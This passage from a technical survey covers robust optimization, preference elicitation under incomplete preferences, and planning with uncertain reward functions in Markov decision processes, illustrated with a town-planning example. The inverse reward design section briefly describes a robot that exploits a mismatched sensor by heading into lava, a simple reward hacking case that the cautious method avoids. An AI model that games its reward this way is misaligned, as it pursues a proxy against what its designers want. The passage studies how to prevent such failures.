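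If the functions represent possible exchange rates between homes and land, switching between them is hard to defend, because a coin toss has no bearing on the rate. If the residents have no exchange rate at all, the case for permitting either box is stronger, because they would never see the contents and wish they had taken the other box. Even so, the losses add up for an agent that uses this permission often. A council that took the right box 100 times would end up, on average, 50 points behind on both functions.

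*Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that this conflict extends beyond one puzzle. It identifies a few individually plausible constraints on decision theories for ambivalent agents and proves that no such theory can satisfy them all.

### Other ways to settle a gap

An agent that has narrowed its options to C and D can also pick one at random, apply a fixed tie-breaker or a second criterion, search for a better plan, or ask its *principal*, the person or group it acts for.

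| Method | Main cost | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the default | Forgone gains | Whoever sets the default or the order of offers |
| Random choice | Nobody can predict the result | A dealer, if the agent forgets what it refused |
| Fixed tie-breaker | An arbitrary ranking decides every gap | A bidder who knows the tie-breaker |
| Second criterion | A minor concern may decide major questions | A bidder who adds decoys, if the criterion depends on the menu |
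| More search | Time and computation | Anyone who gains from delay |
| Question to the principal | The principal's attention | Whoever words the question |

**Random choice** is easy, and researchers have since trained AI agents to choose at random between certain options that their preferences don't rank. Without memory, it can lead to repeated losses. A dealer can keep swapping building plots for meadows and back, making both kinds of plot slightly worse each time round. If each round lowers both utility functions by half a point, a council that tosses a coin over each of 100 offers accepts about 50 of them, goes round about 25 times and loses about 12 points on both. A council that tosses the coin once, to choose between whole plans that no other plan beats, avoids this kind of loss.

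**A fixed tie-breaker** prevents such losses if it gives the agent a consistent ranking. "Choose the plan with more points on u1" does, but "take the newest offer" would move the council from X+ to Y and then to X. A consistent tie-breaker can still be exploited. A developer who knows that u1 is the tie-breaker can submit a plan scoring 4.6 and 4.1. It passes the test against N and beats D, although choosing it over D gains the town only 0.1 on u1 and loses 3.4 on u2. This is a mild Goodhart failure, since the developer has optimized for the tie-breaker. The default limits the damage, because the winning plan must still score at least 4 on both functions.

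**A second criterion**, such as building cost, brings in something the council cares about, much as Levi's later tests do. Hill (2018) ties the choice of criterion to the stakes. In his theory, a preference is indeterminate when the agent's confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. The agent can then rely only on the beliefs it holds with enough confidence, or act on hunches.

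Some criteria depend on which other options are available. Gerasimou (2015) models deferring a choice and keeping the status quo as separate responses to incomplete preferences. In this model, an agent looks for an option that nothing beats and that beats something else. If the menu contains only C and D, the agent finds none. Suppose C's developer submits a slightly worse copy of C, scoring 4.9 and 5.9. C beats the copy and D beats nothing, so the agent chooses C. Gerasimou uses the model to explain why such decoys have a stronger effect when people can defer the choice.

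**More search** can make the gap irrelevant. If the architects find a plan that scores 5.2 and 7.8, it beats both C and D. But a wider search also finds more plans like C, which does well on u1 and u2 but badly on a reading that nobody has written down.

**Asking the principal** takes little effort if the assistant first drops every plan that is not a unanimous improvement on N, which leaves only the choice between C and D. The question can also reveal something that the two utility functions omit. For example, a resident choosing between C and D may notice that C removes the river wall, and mention the floods. If the residents have no answer, the assistant has to use one of the other methods.

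## 1973 to 2015: Robust optimization and the price of robustness

Engineers and planners often know what they want but not the exact data their plans depend on, such as prices or the strength of a material. Researchers in *robust optimization*, a branch of operations research (the mathematical study of planning), look for plans that work for every case in a set of possible data. They have measured how much worse the best plan becomes as that set grows, and since the 2010s some have applied the same methods to uncertain utility functions.

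### Plans that work for every value in a set

A linear program chooses quantities x1, …, xn to maximize a weighted sum of them, subject to constraints such as a1x1 + … + anxn ≤ b. Suppose the town plans 100 repair jobs on its cottages. Let xj be the share of job j the town carries out, aj the estimated cost of that job ($10,000 for each), and b the budget of $1,050,000. On these estimates, the town can afford all 100 jobs with $50,000 to spare. But the actual cost of each job may differ from its estimate by up to $1,000.

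The *robust counterpart* of this program requires the constraint to hold for every combination of costs in an *uncertainty set*. If the objective is uncertain too, the planner maximizes its worst value over the set, which is the maximin rule. The town's test of unanimous improvement has the same form as a robust constraint, because it requires u(x) ≥ u(N) for every u in the admissible set.

An uncertainty set usually has infinitely many members, so the counterpart has infinitely many constraints. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) explains when a computer can still find the best plan. For example, if linear inequalities describe the set, the counterpart is equivalent to an ordinary linear program of moderate size.

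### Boxes and ellipsoids

In 1973, Allen Soyster studied the simplest set, a *box*, in which each coefficient can lie anywhere in its own interval from aj − δj to aj + δj. The worst case is that every coefficient is at its most harmful value at once, so the constraint becomes:

a1x1 + … + anxn + δ1|x1| + … + δn|xn| ≤ b

For the repairs, every job now counts as $11,000. All 100 would cost $1.1 million, and the council can afford only about 95.

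If the errors are random and independent, they are very unlikely to all go the wrong way together. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore proposed an *ellipsoid*, a set without the corners of the box, where many coefficients are at their extremes at once. It replaces the sum of the possible errors with a multiple Ω of the square root of their summed squares:

a1x1 + … + anxn + Ω √(δ1²x1² + … + δn²xn²) ≤ b

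For 100 jobs the square root is $10,000. If the errors are independent and symmetric around the estimates, the chance of going over budget is at most exp(−Ω²/2). With Ω = 3 this limit is 1.1 percent. The reserve is then $30,000 instead of $100,000, so the council can do all the jobs. With Ω = 5.24 the limit is about one in a million.

The square root makes the problem a conic quadratic program instead of a linear program, as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*. Conic quadratic programs are a larger class that computers can also solve efficiently.

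### How tiny errors ruin optimal plans

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski illustrate the need for protection with an antenna made of 40 rings. The designer gives each ring a weight so that the antenna responds at a strength between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as weakly as possible in most others. The optimal design reduces the unwanted response to 0.018. They then simulated 100 copies in which each weight had a random error of up to 0.1 percent, and the unwanted response was between 97 and 536. Errors this small can have such an effect only if the design depends on very large weights that cancel almost exactly.

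This is a Goodhart failure, with the calculated response as the proxy and the response of a real antenna as the goal. The optimizer found a design that was excellent only if the weights were exact. When the researchers designed the antenna to withstand errors of 0.1 percent, the calculated unwanted response was 0.065 with an ellipsoidal uncertainty set and 0.110 with a box-shaped one. Both designs performed almost as well in simulations with errors of 2 percent.

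To see how common such failures are, they tested 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection for testing software. Many coefficients in these programs are numbers like 8.598819, which probably describe a machine or process that nobody has measured to seven digits. The researchers treated such coefficients as uncertain and left simple ones, such as 1, unchanged. They found the optimal plan for each program, then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01 percent. In 13 programs, the plan now violated at least one constraint by more than 50 percent of the required amount.

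One constraint in a program called PILOT4 shows how this happens. It requires a total of at least 23.4. The optimal plan meets it exactly, as the difference between two amounts of about 105,000. An error of 0.1 percent in the coefficients can shift that difference by 105, or 450 percent of the requirement. (The 2002 paper prints the error as 0.01 percent, but these amounts fit only 0.1 percent.)

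In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) reported that robust plans withstanding errors of 0.1 percent never lost more than 1 percent of the objective, which they called surprising. In another example, a truss of elastic bars deformed 17 times as much under a stray load a hundredth of the size as under the load it was designed for. A robust truss was only 0.24 percent less stiff under the main load.

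These losses are low partly because the sets are small. For some NETLIB programs, a standard robust plan loses a percentage of its objective value about four times the percentage by which the data can vary. Errors of 0.1 percent would reduce the value by about 0.4 percent, but errors of 10 percent would reduce it by about 40 percent. Someone choosing a set of utility functions usually faces larger errors, since two reasonable readings of a town's values can differ by far more than 0.1 percent.

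### A budget for errors

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a set that keeps the program linear without assuming that every coefficient takes its worst value at once. The planner chooses a number Γ, and the plan must withstand any Γ coefficients taking their worst values while the others equal their estimates. If Γ is 0, the plan has no protection, and if Γ is n, the set is Soyster's box.

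Let ej = δj|xj| be the *exposure* of coefficient j, the most that an error in it can add to the total. The constraint is then:

a1x1 + … + anxn + (the sum of the Γ largest exposures) ≤ b

Picking out the largest exposures does not look like a linear operation, but the planner can avoid it by adding a variable t and a variable pj for each coefficient:

a1x1 + … + anxn + Γt + p1 + … + pn ≤ b, with t + pj ≥ ej, t ≥ 0 and pj ≥ 0 for every j

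If t and the pj meet these conditions, any Γ exposures add up to at most Γt + p1 + … + pn. The Γ largest exposures add up to exactly this amount when t equals the Γth largest exposure and each pj is the amount, if any, by which ej exceeds t. So a plan satisfies the original constraint exactly when suitable values of t and the pj exist, and a solver can find them along with the plan. Every condition is linear once a variable yj with −yj ≤ xj ≤ yj replaces each |xj|. Linearity also makes the method convenient when the quantities must be whole numbers, as when the council cannot do half a job.

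What happens if more than Γ coefficients go wrong? Bertsimas and Sim proved that if the errors are independent, symmetric around the estimates and never larger than δj, the constraint still holds with high probability. The chance of a violation is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). The proof has four steps, in which ηj is the error in coefficient j as a fraction of δj:

1. The plan keeps a reserve equal to the sum of the Γ largest exposures, so a violation requires the actual errors to add up to more than the reserve.
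2. Dividing by the smallest of those Γ exposures and rearranging shows that a violation also requires g1η1 + … + gnηn > Γ, where every gj is between 0 and 1.
3. For any positive number s, the chance that a random sum Z exceeds Γ is at most the average of exp(s(Z − Γ)). Since the errors are independent, this average is a product with one factor for each error, and each of those factors is at most exp(s²/2).
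4. The bound is therefore exp(ns²/2 − sΓ), which is smallest when s = Γ/n and then equals exp(−Γ²/2n).

With 200 uncertain coefficients, a Γ of about 43, or about a fifth of them, keeps the chance of violating the constraint to at most 1 percent. A tighter bound in the same paper lowers this Γ to about 34. Because independent errors cancel, Γ can be a smaller share of the coefficients when there are more of them. The simple bound requires a Γ of 136 for 2,000 coefficients, or 7 percent of them, but 9.6 for ten coefficients, which is close to the full box's 10.

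Bertsimas and Sim tested the trade-off on a problem of choosing among 200 items to maximize their total value without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000. Each item weighed between 20 and 29 units, give or take 10 percent. The best unprotected selection was worth 5,592, and the best selection under Soyster's box was worth 5,283, or 5.5 percent less. With Γ = 36.8, this loss, the *price of robustness* of the title, was only 1.54 percent, and the chance of exceeding the limit was at most 0.57 percent.

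The bound can fail when the errors are not independent. For the 100 repair jobs, a Γ of 30 gives a reserve of $30,000 and a bound of 1.1 percent on the chance of overspending. But suppose one firm does all the work and its wage costs determine every error, so that every job is off by the same amount, equally likely to be anywhere between −$1,000 and $1,000. The council then overspends the reserve whenever that amount is above $300, which happens 35 percent of the time.

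Symmetry can also fail, because an optimizer working from noisy estimates tends to pick jobs whose estimates happen to be too low. The true costs of the chosen jobs are then higher than their estimates on average.

### Sets of utility functions built from answers

In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* (2015), Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage applied the worst-case approach to preferences. They argued that fitting a single utility function to a person's answers is risky when many nearby functions fit equally well. Their method, *preference robust optimization*, keeps every function that agrees with the answers and with general facts about the person, such as risk aversion. It then uses maximin to choose the option with the highest worst-case expected utility across those functions.

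For example, an investor can have $400 for certain or a 60 percent chance of $1,000. Every utility function in the set has u($0) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1. Each function rises with the amount of money but never becomes steeper, so the investor is either averse to risk or indifferent to it. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 under every function. The utility of $400 could be as low as 0.4, if the investor is indifferent to risk, so the method picks the gamble.

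Now the investor answers one question, saying they prefer $100 for certain to a 55 percent chance of $1,000. So u($100) is at least 0.55, and because the function never becomes steeper, u($400) must be at least 0.70. The method now picks the certain $400 instead of its first choice, which would have been a bad one for this investor.

Each answer adds a linear inequality of this kind, so finding the worst function is usually a linear program. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) builds sets this way for outcomes with more than one attribute, which is closer to the town's situation. A planner who already has a plausible utility function can instead use the set of all functions near it. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) describes both this approach and the use of comparisons.

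Fixing the values of the worst and best outcomes gives all the functions the common unit that maximin needs. This does not work for the town's plans, because A is the best and B the worst under u1, and the reverse is true under u2.

### Choosing the questions

A large set of utility functions can make the decision too cautious, but people will answer only a limited number of questions, so much recent research looks for questions that shrink the set quickly. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, find the amount of money whose utility varies most across the set, then choose the odds of a gamble so that the answer halves that range of utilities.

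The investor's question comes from their main example, which assumes that no utility function rises more than ten times as steeply as a straight line from $0 to $1,000. This means u($100) can be anywhere between 0.1 and 1. The midpoint is 0.55, so the question compares $100 with a 55 percent chance of $1,000. An older method picks the amount at random. If it picks $700, the possible range is only 0.7 to 1, and the question uses an 85 percent chance of $1,000. The answer to the $100 question removes half of the area between the highest and lowest possible curves, while the answer to the $700 question removes a sixth.

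Chen and colleagues prove that their set shrinks to the person's true utility function as the number of questions grows, but the rate they guarantee is slow. With the same limit on steepness, their formula requires about 4,400 questions to ensure that every remaining function is within 0.1 of the true one everywhere. In their numerical tests, the set shrank much faster than with earlier methods. If the questions end early, Chen and colleagues pick one representative function from the set, which gives up the protection of considering all of them.

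Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, extend the approach to *prospect theory*, which describes how people treat gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. The decision is how much capital a firm must add to a risky position to make it acceptable, given a set of possible utility functions and probability distortions. They prove that the largest amount required under any member of the set equals the smallest amount that is acceptable under every member. Worst-case reasoning and unanimity give the same answer here because each member's requirement is an amount of money.

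*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) combines several healthcare objectives using uncertain weights and gives each weight an interval estimated from data, much like Soyster's box. Researchers in reinforcement learning have also begun to train AI models against the worst case over several learned reward functions.

### How large the set should be

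The town's plans show how the size of the set affects the choice. Suppose the council accepts that an exchange rate exists, with a weight w on u1 and 1 − w on u2, and thinks that it is somewhere around 0.5. The assistant uses maximin over an interval of weights:

| Weights on u1 in the set | Plan chosen | Worst score in the set | Score if w is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | B | 7 | 7 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | B | 6 | 7 |
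| 0.3 to 0.7 | D | 5.4 | 6 |
| 0 to 1 | C | 5 | 5.5 |

If the true w is 0.5, the price of robustness is 1 point for the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 and 1.5 points for the full range. If the true w is 0.9, B scores 3, a point less than doing nothing, while C scores 5.1 and D 4.8. The narrow interval provides no more protection than a single weight, because the assistant picks the same extreme plan in both cases. The full range gives up some value even compared with D.

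In robust optimization, the planner can settle this trade-off by choosing an acceptable chance of violation and calculating Γ. If the council had estimated a plan's benefit to each of 200 residents, with independent errors, a Γ of 43 would protect the estimated total. The calculation doesn't apply to u1 and u2 because they are not two noisy measurements of one quantity, and more readings would not cancel out their disagreement.

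### Uncertain data and unsettled values

A repair job has a true cost. The council can narrow its uncertainty about that cost by asking for quotes, and the final bill removes the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues similarly assume that a person has one true, unchanging utility function and that every answer agrees with it. They warn that a wrong answer can exclude the true function from every later set. The investor in their example has a true utility of 0.61 for $100. If the investor mistakenly chose the 55 percent gamble, every later set would contain only functions that give $100 a utility of 0.55 or lower.

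A person with preference gaps has no true utility function for the method to exclude. The method treats their forced choices as information, as the learning algorithm in Benavoli and colleagues' model does, and shrinks the set until only one function is left. Its questions also focus on the amounts where the set is widest, which may well be the amounts where the person's values don't determine a choice.

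A single question can do this damage in the town. Suppose the assistant starts with all weights from 0 to 1 and asks whether homes should count for more than open land. The councillors have no view but must answer, and they say no, which leaves weights from 0 to 0.5. The worst score of B is now 7, against 6 for D and 5.5 for C, so maximin switches from C to B. The answer revealed nothing about the councillors' values, but it removed the functions that protected the cottages.

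If the councillors could report that they cannot compare the two, as Benavoli and colleagues propose, the set would not change. But sometimes they would report this only because they had not finished thinking, and the town would then pay for protection it does not need.

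## 2000 to 2021: Planning with a set of possible reward functions

The town chose among six finished plans, but many decisions are made in steps, and each step affects what is possible next. AI researchers model such problems as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that scores each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Since 2000, researchers have developed ways to plan when everything in the process is known except the reward function.

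### Why a policy's value is linear in the reward

Suppose the town decides once a decade what to do with one of its cottages. A sound cottage has a 50 percent chance of leaking by the next decade. A leaking cottage keeps leaking unless the town repairs it, in which case it is sound a decade later. Each decade counts half as much as the one before.

A sound cottage scores 3 points a decade and a leaking one scores 0. A decade of repairs subtracts c points, because the machinery churns up the meadow. The council has not agreed how to weigh homes against open land, so c could be anything from 0 to 5.

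The *occupancy frequency* f(s, a) is the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. For a policy that repairs every leak, let x be the frequency of sound decades and y the frequency of repair decades. The cottage starts sound, which adds 1 to x. A sound decade is followed by another sound decade half the time and by a repair decade otherwise, and a repair decade is always followed by a sound one. With a discount factor of 0.5 per decade, x = 1 + 0.5(0.5x + y) and y = 0.5 × 0.5x, so x = 1.6 and y = 0.4.

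| Policy | Sound | Leaking, under repair | Leaking, left alone | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair leaks | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.8 − 0.4c |
| Ignore leaks | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 4 |

A policy's value is the sum of each frequency times its reward, written r · f. The value is therefore linear in the reward function, just as a weighted sum of u1 and u2 is linear in the weights. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its frequencies, and each reward function is a set of weights on those coordinates. The rules for choosing among plans also apply to policies, but there are far more policies. Ten states with five actions each allow almost 10 million policies, even without randomizing.

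A *reward-uncertain* decision process replaces the single reward function with the set R of all reward functions r that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Cr ≤ d. These inequalities can come from an expert's rough limits, answers to questions or past behavior. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell used linear inequalities to describe the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. For example, if the council has always repaired its leaking cottages, and was right to do so, c is at most 2.

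### Minimax regret in two alternating programs

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2009, apply minimax regret to policies. The planner chooses a policy f, and an imagined adversary then chooses a reward function r from R and a rival policy g, so as to make the planner's loss as large as possible:

min over f, max over g and r, of r · g − r · f

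Dynamic programming does not solve this problem directly. It treats each step separately, so it would let the adversary set c to 0 in one decade and 5 in the next, although the council's values would not have changed. Regan and Boutilier instead alternate between two programs that keep the reward function fixed over time:

1. The *master program* has a list of pairs (g, r), which starts out empty. It finds the policy f with the smallest number δ such that r · g − r · f is at most δ for every pair on the list.
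2. The *adversary's program* takes f and finds the pair (g, r) in the whole set that gives f the largest regret.
3. If that regret is larger than δ, the pair goes on the list and the master program runs again. If the two are equal, f has the smallest possible maximum regret.

On the cottage, the method takes three rounds:

| Round | Policy from the master program | δ | Adversary's reply | Regret |
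|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair leaks | 0 | c = 5, ignore leaks | 1.2 |
| 2 | Ignore leaks | 0 | c = 0, repair leaks | 0.8 |
| 3 | Draw lots: 40% repair, 60% ignore | 0.48 | Either of the above | 0.48 |

The method, known as *constraint generation*, needs few rounds because most pairs never affect the solution. The adversary's program is the slow part because it must find the best policy for each reward function it considers, which takes a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. Regan and Boutilier found exact solutions feasible only for small problems. Allowing fractions in place of yes or no made the computation far faster, and the error in the minimax regret averaged well under 10 percent.

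Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

### Questions that shrink the set

Regan and Boutilier use the regret calculation to decide what to ask. They ask questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", which an interviewer can rephrase as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. Suppose the assistant asks whether c is at least 2.5. If the answer is yes, ignoring leaks is best for every remaining value of c, so the regret falls from 0.48 to zero, even though the council still has not determined c to within 2.5 points. If the answer is no, the smallest possible maximum regret is 0.16.

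They compared two ways of choosing the next question. One halves the widest remaining interval. The other multiplies each interval's width by how often the current policy, or the adversary's, uses that state and action. They tested both on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, which gives 50 unknown rewards per problem. With the second method, the policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions on average, and regret fell to zero after fewer than 100. At the end, the second method's intervals had 67.8 percent of their original total width, compared with 15.6 percent for the first method's.

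A larger test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 90 states, ten actions and 900 rewards. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 percent of the rewards. When the same method of choosing questions used maximin policies instead, the questions covered 68 percent.

These results are encouraging for people with incomplete values because a planner can often find a good policy while most comparisons stay open. However, Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a sign that the reward lies within a small distance of b, which is right for a tie but wrong for a preference gap. If the councillors could not say whether c is at least 2.5, the planner would set c to about 2.5 and conclude that ignoring leaks is best, as if they had decided how much the meadow is worth.

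### Policies that are best for some reward function

The adversary's rival policy must be optimal for the reward function the adversary chooses. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call a policy *nondominated* if it is optimal for some reward function in R, which is E-admissibility applied to policies. Given a complete list of nondominated policies, the planner can replace the adversary's hard program with one small linear program per listed policy. On random problems with three to seven states, this took roughly a tenth of the time.

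Their algorithm for building the list, πWitness, starts with a policy that is optimal for one arbitrary reward function. It then changes a listed policy's action in one state and uses a linear program to look for a reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If it finds one, it adds the optimal policy for that reward function. The list is complete when no such change to any listed policy leads to another addition.

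The length of the list depends much more on the number of separate components in the reward function than on the number of states:

| States | Reward components | Nondominated policies (average) | Time in seconds (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 2 | 11.3 | 4.9 |
| 64 | 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| 64 | 6 | 760 | 1,178 |
| 64 | 8 | 6,116 | 80,642 |

So planning for more cottages may add little work, but each additional thing the residents care about can add a lot. The last row represents more than 22 hours of computing for a world with only 64 states.

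Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, reduced the time needed to find the nondominated policies by using the inequalities of Ng and Russell. These divide R into regions with flat boundaries, and one policy is optimal throughout each region. For the cottage, the regions are the values of c below 2 and above 2. The algorithm starts in one region, crosses each boundary to find the neighboring policy, and repeats this until it finds no new regions. Its running time is proportional to the number of nondominated policies, while the running time of πWitness grows faster than that number.

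They also tested an approximate version that explores only the regions along random straight lines. On problems with 64 states, four reward components and about 10,700 nondominated policies, it came within 1 percent of the true minimax regret in 33 seconds, using about 840 policies. An approximate version of πWitness did not get that close within the 20-minute limit. Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* addresses the same problem by adding and removing policies during the questioning.

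### An adversary who picks the reward

Maximin is easier to compute. The adversary only has to find the reward function that makes r · f smallest, without looking for a rival policy, so the problem is a linear program. The drawback is that maximin is cautious, as it was with the town's plans. In earlier work, Xu and Mannor computed every efficient compromise between a policy's performance under the best-guess reward function and its performance in the worst case.

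Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) uses maximin to learn from an expert's behavior. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed, with unknown weights that are nonnegative and add up to 1. An apprentice chooses a policy, and an adversary chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst relative to the expert. The apprentice can always do at least as well as the expert in this game, because for any fixed weights some policy is at least as good as the expert's, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first.

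Their algorithm keeps a weight for each feature. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, then raises the relative weight of the features on which this policy does worst relative to the expert. After the last round, it returns a random mixture of all the policies it has found. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

In a driving simulation, an expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. An older algorithm, which matches the expert's feature totals, did the same. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. Syed and Schapire also used a deliberately bad expert, who drove slowly, hit cars 2.23 times per second and often left the road. Their algorithm learned from this expert to drive at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road.

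The improvement comes from knowing in advance that speed is good and collisions are bad. A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, any difference from the expert counts as a loss under some weighting, so the apprentice can only copy the expert. This is a form of freezing, with the expert's policy as the default. Later AI researchers also compared policies with a baseline in other settings.

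In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) define R as the set of reward functions under which the expert's policy falls short of the optimum by at most ε. Unlike Syed and Schapire, they apply maximin to this set without subtracting the expert's score. In their example, the expert takes a route worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, while a second route is worth 90 under both. If ε is 25, both reward functions are in R. Syed and Schapire's comparison penalizes the second route for scoring 10 points less than the expert's route under the first reward function. Maximin picks the second route because its worst score is 90, compared with 70 for the expert's route.

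Huang and colleagues prove that a computer can solve this problem exactly in polynomial time. They also give a simpler method whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. In one test, the expert had crossed a map with four types of terrain, and the program planned a route across a larger map with a fifth type. Its policy avoided the unfamiliar terrain completely, while a program that gave that terrain a random reward drove across it.

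Another test used a cart that balances a pole, with a blue block to the left of the center and a yellow block to the right. The program first learned from an expert who had encountered only the blue block and kept away from it, and its policy avoided both blocks. It then received data from a second expert, who had encountered only the yellow block and moved past it freely, and it let the cart move further to the right. Each expert's behavior removed some reward functions from R, which made the cautious policy less restrictive.

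### When the consequences are uncertain too

A planner may also not know how the world responds to its actions, as when a doctor does not know how a patient will react to a treatment. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, compute minimax regret when both costs and transition probabilities are uncertain. They show that a policy's regret is the expected sum of its shortfalls at each step, where an action's shortfall is the extra cost of taking it and then acting optimally, compared with acting optimally from that step on. This decomposition makes dynamic programming possible. The result is exact if the uncertainty in each state is independent of that in the others.

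The uncertainty at one step is often connected to the uncertainty at the next. A patient who responds badly on Monday probably has the same underlying condition on Tuesday, but an adversary that chooses a new model at every step could change the condition overnight. The calculated regret would then be too high, which is the problem that led Regan and Boutilier to avoid dynamic programming. Rigter and colleagues let the adversary change the model only every n steps. A larger n gives a closer estimate of the regret but takes longer to compute.

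They tested several methods on 250 random medical problems with 20 health levels, seven days and three treatments. They divided each method's maximum regret by that of the worst method on the same problem. The averages ranged from 0.497 for the best method to 0.906 for the worst. Across their three kinds of problem, the new method generally did best, and it improved with larger n. An exact program for finding the best simple policy also did well on the other two kinds but could not solve the medical problems within ten minutes. The earlier leading method did poorly because it compares each action only with the alternative that has the lowest immediate cost and ignores what follows.

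### The stated reward as evidence

All these methods start from a set of possible reward functions. Most designers instead write down one reward function and test it in a few situations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot treat the written function as evidence about what its designer wants. They assume that the designer probably chose a function that leads to good behavior in the environment where they tested it. In their model, the probability of stating the weights w̃ when the true weights are w* is proportional to

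exp(β × the true reward of the behavior that w̃ produces in the training environment)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The robot applies Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible w*. If two reward functions would lead to the same behavior in training, the evidence does not favor either of them.

Their main example is a robot that an engineer, Alice, trains to reach a target while preferring dirt paths to grass. The training maps are 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. In use, the robot meets maps that contain 5 percent lava, which Alice did not think of. A robot that takes her reward function literally treats lava as harmless and may drive through it. The new method takes into account that no training map contained lava, so a function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior on those maps as Alice's.

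Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava, because maximizing the average reward over the remaining functions is the same as maximizing one function, their mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample reward functions and choose the route with the best worst case. The planner can pick the worst function once for the whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses two unknown terrains, and one function scores them −10 and 10 while another scores them 10 and −10. The worst total for the route is 0, but the worst case taken step by step is −20. The step-by-step version did substantially better in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' preliminary tests, since it needs only one sampled function that penalizes lava, not one that penalizes every dangerous terrain. Huang and colleagues suggest that this version may be too pessimistic.

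Worst-case planning also needs a common zero point. If a designer shifts each reward function so that one of two actions always scores zero, the robot takes that action unless every sampled function favors the other. This makes the zero-scoring action the default, much as Bewley's inertia rule does. If the zero is the starting position, the robot stays where it is when the reward functions disagree strongly. In the preliminary tests, the best zero was the average behavior in training, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, also describes comparison with a baseline as a way to plan cautiously.

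The main experiment measured how often the robot entered lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, the method reliably avoided lava. It also resisted a simple form of reward hacking, tested with two sensors whose readings had always matched in training. After training, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that took the reward function literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to the place that both sensors identified as the target.

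In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 numerical measurements of each square. When Alice's reward function was a weighted sum of these measurements, the results were about as good as before. When a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, both the literal and the cautious robot did worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

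Inverse reward design can therefore prevent a Goodhart failure caused by something the designer forgot, unlike a set built only from the designer's readings. It works only if the forgotten thing shows up in the robot's measurements and the possible reward functions include a good approximation of the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw only terrain colors, probably no weighted sum of them would represent what Alice wants. The method also treats every novelty as a threat, so the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava. The researchers expect that a robot will need to ask the designer about such cases.

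### When sources of reward information conflict

A robot may learn about a person from several sources, such as instructions and past choices, and these can contradict each other. In an example from *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021), Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may only want to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation. If both sources provide strong evidence, Bayes' rule gives every reward function a very low probability, and the result is likely to be meaningless.

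Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to keep a broad range of reward functions instead. In another of their examples, an assistant can book Alice a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 or a one-hour flight for $9. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. A reward function inferred only from her request makes the $9 flight best, and one inferred only from her past purchases makes the $1 flight best. The other two flights are best only under reward functions between these, so the range should include them, and the assistant should ask Alice before booking.

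Their method, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design*, mixes behaviors instead of reward weights. It simulates a person who acts sometimes on the first reward function and sometimes on the second, in varying proportions, and infers a single reward function that would explain each mixture. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that optimizing any reward function inferred this way yields at least as much true reward as optimizing the worse of the two original functions. This guarantee is weak if both original functions are badly wrong. A broader variant lets each feature take its weight from either source, so it also covers cases where the sources are wrong about different things.

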